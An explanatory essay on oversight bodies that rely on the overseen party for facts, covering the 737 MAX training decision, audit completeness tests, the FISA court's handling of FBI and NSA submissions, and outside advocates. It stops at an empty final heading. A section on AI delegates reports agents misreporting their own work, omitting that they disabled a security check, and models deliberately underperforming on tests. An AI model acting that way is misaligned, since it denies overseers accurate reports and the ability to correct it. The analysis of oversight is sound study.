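# Oversight bodies that depend on the overseen party for information

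## What it means for a reviewer to depend on the party under review

Courts, legislative committees, regulators and auditors often have to judge an organisation largely on what that organisation tells them. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well documented example. A group within the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly the new model. In June 2015 Boeing staff briefed the group on MCAS, flight software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and said that it could act only during one unusual high-speed turn. That was true at the time, but Boeing then changed the design so that the software could act at almost any speed, including around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly, but not the group that sets the training. In August 2016 that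 group provisionally decided to require a computer course of a few hours instead of sessions in a full-flight simulator, which would have cost the airlines far more.

Boeing later admitted all this in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice (2021), along with the fact that two of its pilots, who discovered the change in November 2016, deceived the training group about it. According to the agreement, which Courthouse News quoted, the group based its decision on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". Faulty sensor readings later set off the software on two flights whose pilots could not regain control, as PBS reported in *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Boeing's admissions concern the training decision and do not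 establish that simulator training would have saved either aircraft.

The FAA group could approve Boeing's proposal, demand more training or refuse, but it lacked one fact that Boeing had. This arrangement turns up in many other places, and a few terms help describe it. A *review body* is a court, committee, regulator, auditor or evaluator whose job is to judge another party's conduct. The *overseen party* is the agency, company or AI system whose conduct the review body judges.

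### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Having the right to make a decision is different from controlling how it comes out. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority", and they trace the gap between the two to information. In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The boss discovers which project is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate discovers which is best for him with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite and gains B. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because on average it still brings her a share α of B. Her expected gain is

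E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

less the cost of her own investigating. Some invented numbers show what this implies. Let E be 0.2, e be 0.9 and α be 0.6. In a hundred decisions the boss then chooses for herself in 20, waves through the subordinate's proposal in 72, and does nothing in the remaining 8. She has formal authority in all hundred, yet in 72 of them the subordinate has settled the matter. She is also right to wave his proposals through, since doing so brings her 0.63 of B per decision on average, before costs, and refusing everything she could not check would bring her only 0.2.

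Rubber-stamping can be a sensible response from a reviewer who knows little and broadly shares the other side's aims, rather than a sign of laziness or corruption. Aghion and Tirole show that real authority shifts further to the subordinate when the boss has too many matters to supervise or too little time before a decision is due. They also find that a boss's power can reduce the information she receives. If the two sides' aims differ enough, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him once she knows the facts has a reason to tell her less.

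The model fits review bodies imperfectly because it assumes that the subordinate's favourite project always does the boss some good, whereas a regulated company's preferred outcome may harm the public. In that case a regulator would in theory do better to refuse whatever it cannot verify, but a court that did this would issue hardly any surveillance warrants, and a nuclear regulator would license hardly any plants. Most review bodies exist to let some things through, so like the boss, they still have to approve some proposals they cannot verify.

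### Why the dependence arises

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains why regulators seldom manage to find the facts themselves, though in principle they could. Companies learn about the risks of their products in the ordinary course of business, through their own tests and through complaints from customers and workers. Tobacco companies, for example, knew of the dangers of cigarettes decades before the government did. Companies also know better than any outsider what it would cost to change their production process. An agency's own experts tend to know general things, such as what a pollutant does to the lungs, and much less about how a particular factory could emit less of it.

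The gap in expertise is harder to close because independent research takes time and money. As head of the US Food and Drug Administration, David Kessler had one of the agency's laboratories try to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine to their products. Its staff repeated their tests hundreds of times, working almost around the clock, but the results were useless, and weeks of further work produced nothing. Kessler soon got much better information from inside the industry. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators should duplicate what a company already knows only as a last resort, but they also warn against relying on most of what an industry volunteers.

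Legal power to demand documents helps less than one might expect. Legislatures do not always grant it, and Kessler's agency had no general subpoena power in its tobacco case. A company can also delay a demand for long periods through appeals. Most importantly, an agency must know what to ask for, because a company rarely volunteers more than the exact answer. Coglianese and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's 1950 observation that the people best placed to give the information are often the ones "most interested in not doing so".

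In national security, secrecy excludes most of the other people who might correct an agency's account. An agency that wants to wiretap a suspected foreign agent cannot warn the suspect, so nobody appears before the judge to dispute the request. In the US, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), often called the FISA court, hears these requests. Its judges have acknowledged that their review works only if the agency "fully and accurately" provides the relevant information it has. According to Groden (2021), in *Fact-Checking FISA Applications*, the court presumes that an application is truthful. Other courts then routinely refuse to show the application to defendants in later trials, so the government's internal checks are the only safeguard on its accuracy.

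Groden points out that officers draft warrant applications under time pressure, while they are still working out what their investigation is about. A judge who has to rule quickly has even less chance than the officers did to learn what the draft omits.

### Correctness and completeness

*Correctness* is whether what the overseen party reported is true, and *completeness* is whether it reported everything that matters to the decision. Suppose a restaurant owner gives a health inspector a list of ten customer complaints from last year. The inspector could check the list's correctness by calling all ten customers, but those calls would not show whether the owner left out an eleventh complaint.

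Auditors, who check companies' accounts, have built this difference into their methods. A trainee guide from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) describes two separate tests. To check whether recorded sales happened, the auditor picks entries in the company's ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To check whether any sales are missing, the auditor has to work in the opposite direction, from the orders to the ledger, looking for each one.

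The reversed test shows why an omission is harder to catch than a false statement, since it gives the reviewer nothing to check. The reviewer needs a second record that the overseen party did not write or could not easily trim, and sometimes none exists. A 1986 auditing interpretation, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (the US regulator of auditors) withdrew in 2010, gave casinos and some charities as examples, since they take in most of their money as cash and a missing payment may leave no trace outside their own books. Under the same interpretation, auditors could never rely solely on management's assurance that nothing was missing.

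Omission is also easy for the overseen party. Coglianese and colleagues observe that concealment usually takes no initial effort, because silence requires no action. Omission is easy to excuse, too. When one of the Boeing pilots wrote to the other that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", his colleague replied that it was not a lie, since nobody had told them. That was a reasonable defence up to that day, but the training group still lacked the information. Completeness depends on what reached the review body, whatever the motives for leaving something out. An examiner who had checked the 2015 briefing against the 2015 design would have found no errors in it.

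Nobody can report everything, however, so a demand for completeness needs some standard of what matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires whatever a plant's owner gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The difficulty is that the owner makes the first judgement about what is material. Similarly, at Boeing, the pilots' own team was responsible for identifying which facts were relevant to the FAA's training group.

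### Four remedies

Four remedies recur across courts, legislatures, nuclear plants and company accounts:

- A legal duty to tell all obliges the overseen party to volunteer the facts that count against it, and exposes it to punishment if it holds them back.
- An opponent in the room, such as an outside lawyer with a security clearance, has the job of attacking the overseen party's account and asking what it leaves out.
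- Eyes on site, such as inspectors who work inside a plant, let the review body see some things before anyone has decided whether to report them.
- Insiders or third parties who speak directly to the reviewer, such as an employee who reports a cover-up or a bank that confirms a balance, supply a record that the overseen party did not edit.

US audit rules give a rough idea of how much weight such evidence deserves. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current standard on audit evidence, auditors should generally trust a knowledgeable independent source over the company's own records, and evidence they gather themselves over evidence they get indirectly. Questioning the company's staff is not enough on its own. Watching the staff work also has limits, because it shows only what happens while the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when they know they are being watched.

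### AI delegates

An *AI delegate* is an AI system authorized to act or decide for people. A programmer might ask one to repair some software, and it will choose which files to change, edit them, run the tests and report back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a job means passing on authority and responsibility as well as splitting it into parts. They connect this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone acting for another has their own aims and may withhold information. Most current AI agents, they write, arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. They also note that some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust its author, but open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate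 or expensive supervision.

A person who delegates work to an AI agent is in the position of a review body. They can reject the work, undo much of it or switch the agent off, but much of what they know about how it did the job comes from its own report. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected complaints about AI agents from 163,487 Reddit posts. In one case, an agent reported that 15 files were up to date, and the user later found that it had left one of them unchanged. The agent misreported its own actions in 679 of the 6,623 failures the researchers identified. People post what annoys them, so this share doesn't show how often misreporting happens.

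That user caught an incorrect report by checking the files, but reports can also be incomplete. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes a lie by commission, in which a language model states something despite having information that contradicts it, from a lie by omission, in which it leaves out key information without stating anything false. For example, a summary could accurately list every repair but omit that the agent switched off a security check along the way.

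A reviewer can depend on the party under review even when nothing is hidden. Many agents produce a full log of their actions that the user can read. Mittal and colleagues, citing earlier research, call such logs cumbersome to inspect because they list events in order without relating them to the user's request. Reading one can take much of the time that delegating was meant to save. Some users read the logs anyway or check the work in other ways. One participant in the researchers' survey no longer trusts the agent's summary and now examines the code changes before accepting them.

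The survey asked 73 experienced users about 23 types of failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. The more serious they judged a type to be, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Nobody measured how often users actually missed a failure. Users rated bypassing a security control as the most serious type, and only 5 of the 17 people who rated it had ever encountered it. Mittal and colleagues suggest that such failures may happen outside the user's view. If so, we cannot tell from the low figure whether the failure is rare or agents leave it out of their reports.

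## The FISA court and the FBI's applications to it

Congress set up the FISA court in 1978 to have a judge review the government's requests to wiretap suspected foreign spies and terrorists in the United States. The Chief Justice picks eleven federal judges to serve for up to seven years each, and they take turns hearing its cases while still serving on their regular courts. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the judge decides "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant". The judge may ask the applicant for more information but has no investigators to find it.

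### From the case agent to the judge

An application starts with an FBI case agent, who fills in a form explaining why the target seems to be working for a foreign power. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the next steps. Supervisors in the field office, officials at headquarters and FBI lawyers approve the form. A lawyer in the department's National Security Division then writes the application, asking the agent for more details. Once the agent affirms that the draft is accurate, the division usually sends the court an advance version, the "read copy", and the lawyer and the agent deal with any questions from the court. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to gather foreign intelligence, and that normal investigative techniques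 could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or a senior deputy approves the application, and an FBI agent swears to its facts.

The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone line or account in question. If the target is a US citizen, the finding cannot rest solely on activities the First Amendment protects, such as political speech. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government can apply to renew it.

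Many people vouch for the facts in an FBI application to the FISA court, but only a few of them could know those facts firsthand. The lawyer who writes the application has usually not met the sources, and the agent who swears to it may work at headquarters and rely on information from the case agents.

The hearing is an *ex parte proceeding*, meaning only one side appears before the judge. Ordinary search warrants work this way too, but defendants can often challenge those warrants later, while the secrecy of FISA applications usually prevents such a challenge. Since 2015 the court has had a formal system for calling on outside lawyers with security clearances, but it seldom calls on them for an application about one person.

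The law's main substitute for an opponent is the *duty of candor*, the legal duty to tell a court all material facts, including those that weaken one's own case. The professional rules for American lawyers impose it in any ex parte proceeding, and the FISC calls the government's duty before it "heightened". The court's rules also require the government to report a material misstatement or omission as soon as it discovers one. But lawyers can disclose only the facts they know. If an agent never tells the lawyer about an interview that weakens the application, the judge will not learn of it from the lawyer, however candid the lawyer is.

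### The rubber stamp charge

From 1979 to 2012, the FISA court turned down about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, which is why critics have long called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, replied in letters to senators in 2013 that the published totals count only final applications, and that the government often changes or abandons a request after the court's staff or a judge signals a problem. The court then kept its own count. From July through September 2013, 24.4% of matters ended with substantive changes to the information the government provided or the powers it received because of the court's questions or actions. Walton also pointed out that judges rarely refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps either, having turned down only 5 of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012.

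These figures cover only three months and do not distinguish major rewrites from modest ones. But they are good evidence against the claim that nobody reads the applications, because the court changed about a quarter of those it received.

In August 2013 Walton told the *Washington Post* that the court is "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" to it and lacks the capacity to investigate whether the government is breaking its orders. A careful reader can spot a weak inference or a contradiction in an application, but can't detect that the FBI left out a relevant document.

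### The Woods Procedures

In 2000, the government admitted errors in about 75 applications, all connected with counterterrorism, and the court complained. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, its own system for checking applications. Their stated aim is that every application should be "scrupulously accurate".

The case agent must keep a file, called the Woods File, with a document supporting every factual statement in the application. If a statement comes from an informant, the agent must check the description of the informant's reliability with the FBI employee who handles that informant. For a renewal, the agent must re-verify every fact carried over from the previous application. A supervisor then reviews the file and signs a form confirming that it supports every statement.

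Checking an application's statements against the documents in its file mostly tests whether those statements are correct. An agent can document every sentence and still leave out an interview that undermines the application. The procedures require a search for missing facts only about whether the target is or was under criminal investigation and whether the target has ever been an FBI source. Apart from those searches, nothing in the file would alert a supervisor to an omission.

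### Carter Page

In October 2016 the FBI applied to wiretap Carter Page, who had recently been an adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It was investigating whether anyone in the campaign was working with Russia. The court granted the order and renewed it in January, April and June 2017, with a different judge each time. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, published a review of the four applications. His staff had examined more than a million documents and interviewed over a hundred witnesses. They identified 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals, which also repeated the original seven.

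Much of the case against Page came from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents funded. Steele reported that Page had met two powerful Russians, Igor Sechin and Igor Diveykin, in Moscow in July 2016. In October 2016 Page told an FBI informant that he had never met either man. Justice Department lawyers first learned of this denial in January 2017, and all four applications repeated the allegation without mentioning it. The applications also alleged that Trump's campaign manager, Paul Manafort, had used Page as a go-between with Russia. Page had told an informant in August 2016 that he had never met or spoken to Manafort, but the FBI did not tell the lawyers this until June 2017.

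In two of the renewals, the FBI told the court that it had interviewed Steele's main source and found him truthful and cooperative. It left out that he had contradicted parts of Steele's reporting. This omission was harder to see because a judge would have taken the interview as support for Steele.

Horowitz also found inaccurate statements. The FBI overstated to the court how far Steele's earlier information had been corroborated, and falsely said it had been used in criminal proceedings. Following the Woods Procedures would probably have caught this, since they required the agent to clear the description with Steele's handler, which the agent had not done. But five of the seven problems in the first application, and most of the ten that followed, were at least partly omissions.

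In August 2016 the CIA sent the FBI a memo about its past relationship with Page, who had given it information about his contacts with Russians. When a Justice Department lawyer asked about the relationship in September, an FBI agent gave an answer about its timing that the memo contradicted. In June 2017 the question came up again, and Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email from the CIA so that it described Page as "not a source". He sent it to the agent who was about to swear to the last application. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received probation.

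The Justice Department also failed to pass on relevant information to the court. Before the first application was filed, the FBI sent a department lawyer a document containing doubts that Steele himself had expressed about one of his sources. None of the applications mentioned those doubts. So even when a fact reaches the people who owe the court candor, they may overlook it or fail to see that it matters.

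The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had acted intentionally, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. People still argue about whether the errors came from political bias, carelessness or agents who had settled on a theory and overlooked evidence that didn't fit. Whatever the cause, the court first learned of most of these problems on 9 December 2019, over three years after its first order, and only because the inspector general could read the FBI's files.

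### What the court did about it

Eight days later the presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, issued a public order. She called the FBI's conduct "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor" and wrote that the reliability of other FBI applications was also in doubt, because agents had so often made unsupported claims and withheld unhelpful facts in this case. She gave the government until 10 January 2020 to explain, in a sworn statement, how it would ensure that applications were accurate and complete. If it could not make all the changes by then, it also had to explain why the court should trust applications submitted in the meantime.

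The Justice Department then conceded that by the time of the last two applications, if not earlier, it had lacked the evidence to show probable cause. In March 2020 Collyer's successor, James Boasberg, barred any FBI or Justice Department employee under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from helping to prepare applications for the court. He also accepted reforms, including a requirement that agents affirm they had told the department's lawyers everything that might cast doubt on an application. The department's periodic reviews had checked only whether the files supported what an application stated, and the department promised to start looking for relevant facts that an application had left out.

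That last reform directly addressed completeness, which the Woods Procedures barely covered. The others relied on more promises and signatures from the people the court was worried about, because the court had no other way to check.

### Twenty-nine more applications

Page's case was politically charged and could have been an exception. To find out, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General selected 29 applications concerning Americans that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, to compare them with their Woods Files. The FBI could not find the original files for four of them. The office reported apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in each of the other 25.

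The Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court, but judged only 4 of them material. In August 2020 it announced that all 29 applications had still shown probable cause. In another 209 instances, the Woods File lacked required support, which the FBI later found elsewhere in its records. The FBI also inventoried its Woods Files for more than 7,000 applications dating from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files, under 3% of the total, were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

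In the department's view, most of the mistakes were minor and the Page case was unusually bad. The numbers give that view some support, since there were 4 material errors across 29 applications, compared with 17 significant ones in the Page case alone. But the department itself decided which errors were material, and the inspector general expressly made no judgement on whether they were. The audits also began by comparing statements in the applications with the supporting files, and most of what went wrong in the Page applications would have passed that comparison. The audits therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about how often the FBI's stated facts were wrong, but much less about how often it left out important facts.

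The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found that supervisors' reviews had generally left no record of how thorough they were. Justice Department and FBI lawyers inspected a number of applications every year, but field offices knew beforehand which ones the lawyers would inspect and could gather the missing paperwork. The office criticised some of the FBI's and the department's public statements in 2020 for playing down the risk, and recommended that both treat every error as potentially serious.

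### Programmes that the government misdescribed

The FBI could at least have looked up the facts about Page. In 2009 and 2011, the court learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had described entire programmes to it incorrectly.

Since May 2006 the court had allowed the NSA to collect records of a large share of American phone calls, showing who called whom and when but not what they said. Analysts could search them only with phone numbers for which there was reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The NSA also ran each day's new records against an "alert list", and it repeatedly told the court that the numbers on the list had met that standard. In January 2009 the Justice Department reported that this was untrue. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met it. Judge Walton wrote in March that the NSA had broken the rule so often that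 this safeguard had "never functioned effectively", and for some months he made the agency seek the court's approval for individual searches. The NSA said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

The 2011 case concerned Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008 to let the agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate order for each target. The court instead approved the general rules once a year by ruling on documents called certifications. It had understood that the NSA picked up single messages from internet cables. In May 2011 the government disclosed that its equipment sometimes picked up a whole bundle of messages because one of them concerned a target. NSA staff reviewed a sample of about 50,000 items by hand, and Judge John Bates concluded from the results that the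 agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He found some of the rules unlawful, and the NSA changed them. He also noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme.

In both cases the government reported the problem itself, which suggests that its duty to correct the record works, though slowly. The NSA's explanation is more worrying, because threats of punishment can deter an agency from hiding what it knows but do little about one that misunderstands its own systems and describes them wrongly in good faith.

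### The participants filter

Section 702 collection targets foreigners, but it also picks up the messages of Americans who write to a target, and the FBI can search the data for those Americans by name or email address. Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence and have a specific factual basis. Under a 2024 law, FBI staff must write down that basis beforehand and get approval from a lawyer or supervisor except in emergencies, and the Justice Department must review every such search within 180 days.

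An FBI filter let an agent select a case number or a targeted account, see a list of the "participants" who had been in contact with the target, and open the messages of any one of them. The drop-down version also showed how often each person appeared. It was unclear whether choosing a name only sorted results the agent already had or counted as a new search, and in September 2024 the court ordered the government to find out. *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2025-A* (2025), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's annual ruling of 18 March, gives the answer. The Justice Department had reported in February that each selection did run a new query, with the participant's account as the search term. The department could not tell whether those queries had met the legal standard, because it did not then have access to the historical data. The FBI switched the filter off on the department's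 instructions and promised to notify the court before turning it on again.

In the same ruling, the court concluded that the FBI "seems to be improving" in its searches. Reviewers had checked 19,364 queries in 17 field divisions and found that 171, or 0.9%, failed the standard. A ruling in April 2024 had put the failure rate at about 4.2%. The Justice Department had also begun the reviews that the 2024 law required, and 31 of the first 4,732 queries reviewed failed.

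Those percentages cover only the searches that were recorded as searches. The 4,732 were queries that FBI staff had labelled as being about Americans or presumed Americans, and the labels were not always right. In one quarterly report the government counted 2,275 such queries, along with 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. Searches made through the filter had no such labels. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on this surveillance, argues that the reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value" because nobody audited the filter searches. That seems right, though it does not show that most of those searches were improper. Nobody outside the FBI can tell whether they were, and the FBI may not be able to either.

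Two other findings in the ruling concern gaps in the government's knowledge of its own systems. An automatic alert in an FBI system had wrongly marked some items as empty, which could have led the bureau to keep them for too long. The FBI could not work out how many, because it could not tell the automatic marks from those its staff had made. At the NSA, analysts were searching Section 702 data with identifiers from a separate programme that uses a looser definition of foreign intelligence. The government sent the court a "final notice" concluding that in practice this broke no rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not think the information supplied fully supported that conclusion, and ordered the government to provide more. This is the kind of pushback that Walton's figures describe, and the court still depended on the government for the missing information.

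### The ruling of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year in a ruling that was still secret in early December. The public knows about it only from newspaper reports, some based on the administration's unclassified talking points. The American Prospect (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that the judge had objected to tools "created to allow analysts to process messages". VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026) summarises the press coverage more fully. According to that summary, the tools could pull Americans' messages out of the data without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires, and the court held that using them counted as searching for Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. The Justice Department is appealing against parts of the ruling that limit its filters.

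According to the Brennan Center, the reports indicate that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool after the first one closed, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. If so, the department knew about the tool, and its disagreement with the court is over what counts as a search. The 2025 failure was different because the department had to discover what the software was doing. Either side's case is hard to judge while the ruling remains secret. The deadline for releasing it passed in September, several senators have pressed for its publication, and the privacy group EPIC sued for it on 24 November.

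In a report for Congress in early 2026, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, gave a more favourable account of the FBI. The board itself had lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members. The staff credited the bureau with extra training and new accountability measures for improper searches, and described its computer systems as improving but unfinished. Agency fact sheets from March 2026 put the compliance rate of the FBI's searches for Americans at 98.9%. The inspector general had put it at 98.6% in October 2025, but declined to conclude that the problems were entirely over.

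The FBI's searches for Americans also fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The reforms very likely changed how agents run ordinary searches. But the training, approvals and compliance rate apply only to searches that the system classifies as searches, and the court reportedly objected in 2026 to tools that sidestepped those controls.

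### After Section 702 lapsed

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they run out, and that the court keeps its power to supervise them. Since the court approved the current rules for a year, collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that receive demands for data must still comply, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The court set a precedent in 2008, when it held that demands issued under an earlier, expired surveillance law remained binding.

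If Congress does nothing before that date, the government will generally have to return to individual applications, each with a sworn account of the target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, whereas the FBI's inventory of Woods Files implies about 1,300 individual applications a year. Unless the court worked very differently, most Section 702 targets would therefore no longer be covered. Two Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

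Congress could renew the law before then. The heads of the intelligence agencies asked it in November to restore the law, and supporters want to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also want to act before the new Congress sits. The Democratic senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms, above all a requirement for a warrant before agents search for an American. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include renewal.

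A warrant requirement would bring a judge into searches that the FBI now approves internally. But the judge would again decide on facts that the FBI supplied, and the requirement would protect nobody if the agencies did not recognise that they were conducting a search.

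## Outside lawyers in one-sided court proceedings

One way to fix a one-sided hearing is to have a lawyer with a security clearance read what the judge reads and argue against the government. The lawyer can show from the application alone that officials have misread the law or drawn a bad inference, but if an agent has left out a document, the lawyer at first knows no more about it than the judge does.

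The FISA court appointed no outside lawyer for the Carter Page applications. Such a lawyer could have asked what Page had said about the claim that he was Paul Manafort's go-between with Russia, and the question might have led someone to the denial he had already given an informant. But the answer would have come from the FBI, and the lawyer could not have checked it. Such questions are still worth asking because an agent who stays silent can claim an oversight more easily than one who answers a direct question falsely. But to find a fact that nobody at the agency mentions, an advocate needs access to the agency's files or evidence from another source.

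### The FISA court's amici

Congress adopted a mild version of this idea in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, two years after the former contractor Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's collection of phone records. The act set up a panel of security-cleared outside lawyers and experts whom the FISA court can appoint to assist it. Each is called an *amicus* (plural *amici*), or "friend of the court". The presiding judges of the FISA court and its appeal court, the Court of Review, jointly choose at least five people for the panel.

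A judge must appoint an amicus when an application raises what the judge considers a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. In all other cases the judge may decide whether to appoint one. The amicus may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology, and sees the application and any other material the judge considers relevant to the task. The amicus has no client, cannot contact the target, cannot search an agency's files and has no right of appeal.

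The duty to appoint depends on whether an application raises new questions of law, so most applications about a single person fall outside it. The federal courts publish the number of appointments each year, which has usually been in single figures, while the court has handled hundreds of applications or more.

Amici have influenced rulings on questions of law. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data were unlawful, partly because agents did not have to record which searches concerned Americans. Judge Boasberg agreed, the Court of Review upheld his ruling on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules. Agents must now give written reasons before such a search, a requirement that dates from that case.

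In January 2014 Judge John Bates, who had found some of the NSA's rules unlawful in 2011, wrote to Congress on behalf of the federal judiciary to oppose a standing privacy advocate. He argued that most FISA cases depend on the facts about one target, and that an advocate who could neither talk to the target nor investigate would not help a judge assess those facts. He also warned that agencies might volunteer less to the court if an opponent were going to read it. His first argument is right about an advocate with so few powers, but it could equally support giving the advocate more of them. The second is harder to dismiss, because the government itself reported the NSA's errors of 2009 and 2011. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would have reported less if it had faced an opponent in court.

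Critics have wanted amici to be appointed more often and to see more of the government's material. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that would have done both, extending appointments to sensitive cases such as those about political candidates or the press. The amended bill never became law.

The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 gave critics part of what they wanted. It made an amicus the norm in the court's yearly review of the Section 702 rules, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay, but it also confined amici to the issues that the court identifies. Goitein (2026), who runs the Brennan Center's national security programme, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this limit had made matters worse, as had new selection criteria that favour former government staff. In her view, the court still hears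 only from the government in too many cases. The selection criteria are a defensible trade-off, because former officials know which questions to ask an intelligence agency. The limit on issues is harder to defend, because an amicus who notices something odd outside the assigned questions has no clear way to pursue it.

### The certification on drug trafficking

The 2024 law also widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in illicit drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The government then asked the FISA court to approve a new certification, 2024-D, the first under Section 702 to focus mainly on drugs. Three older certifications covered foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In December 2024 the court appointed two amici,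 Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, to help review 2024-D.

On 20 February 2025 the judge found that parts of the procedures for searching the data and for limiting how agencies keep and share information about Americans violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The judge had approved similar procedures for the three older certifications, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court explained the difference in a ruling the following month.

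Under the older certifications on foreign governments and terrorism, the information sought concerned foreign powers and their agents. Under 2024-D the NSA could target any foreigner abroad likely to have or communicate information about the drug trade, even one with no link to a foreign power, and some of the government's examples of targets expressly had no such link. These people talk about many other things, so the judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the intercepted messages would not be foreign intelligence, and many of those might concern Americans. The collection would also pick up more evidence of ordinary drug crime. FBI agents could not search the raw data for their investigations, but the NSA and CIA could pass such evidence to them.

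That reasoning relies only on the text of the government's procedures and its own description of whom it meant to target. A careful judge might have reached the same result alone, so it is unclear from the case how much the amici contributed, but a second lawyer with the same papers can find this sort of problem.

The ruling changed the programme's rules, but the programme continued. The government amended its submission, and the court approved the new version in April 2025. Goitein notes that the judge approved it while acknowledging that the new version would probably bring in more of Americans' communications.

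Jeffress and Mayo also assisted with the yearly review of the older certifications, which shows how narrow the work can be. The judge appointed them on 21 January 2025 and asked whether the new drug definition covered certain activities, whether the procedures were adequate if the government's broad reading was right, and what limits would fix any defect. They filed their brief three weeks later. The law gave the court until 18 March to rule, sixty days after the government's submission. During those weeks the Justice Department, not the amici, told the court the truth about the FBI's participants filter. That information mattered more than any point of interpretation for judging how the FBI had treated Americans' messages.

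### Special advocates in Britain

British courts use *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person may not attend. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the old procedure gave people facing deportation too little chance to contest their cases. A 2013 law extended secret hearings to ordinary civil claims.

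The special advocate reads the secret evidence, argues that the government should disclose more of it, questions the government's witnesses and makes arguments to the judge. The advocate can talk freely with the client before reading that evidence, but afterwards cannot discuss the case with the client without the court's permission, because even an innocent question can reveal a secret. Suppose the evidence places the client in a particular café on 3 March, when the client was in hospital. The advocate cannot ask, "Where were you on 3 March?", because the question would suggest that someone was watching the café. The client could easily refute the allegation but doesn't know about it.

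The advocates themselves have made some of the strongest criticisms. In 2011, when the government proposed to extend secret hearings, more than fifty of them replied publicly that the procedure was inherently unfair. They objected to the ban on taking instructions and said they had no practical way to call evidence to rebut the secret case. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already partly eased the first problem for people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. It ruled in 2009 that they must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Even with those instructions, advocates work mainly with what the agency has produced.

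### MI5 and Agent X

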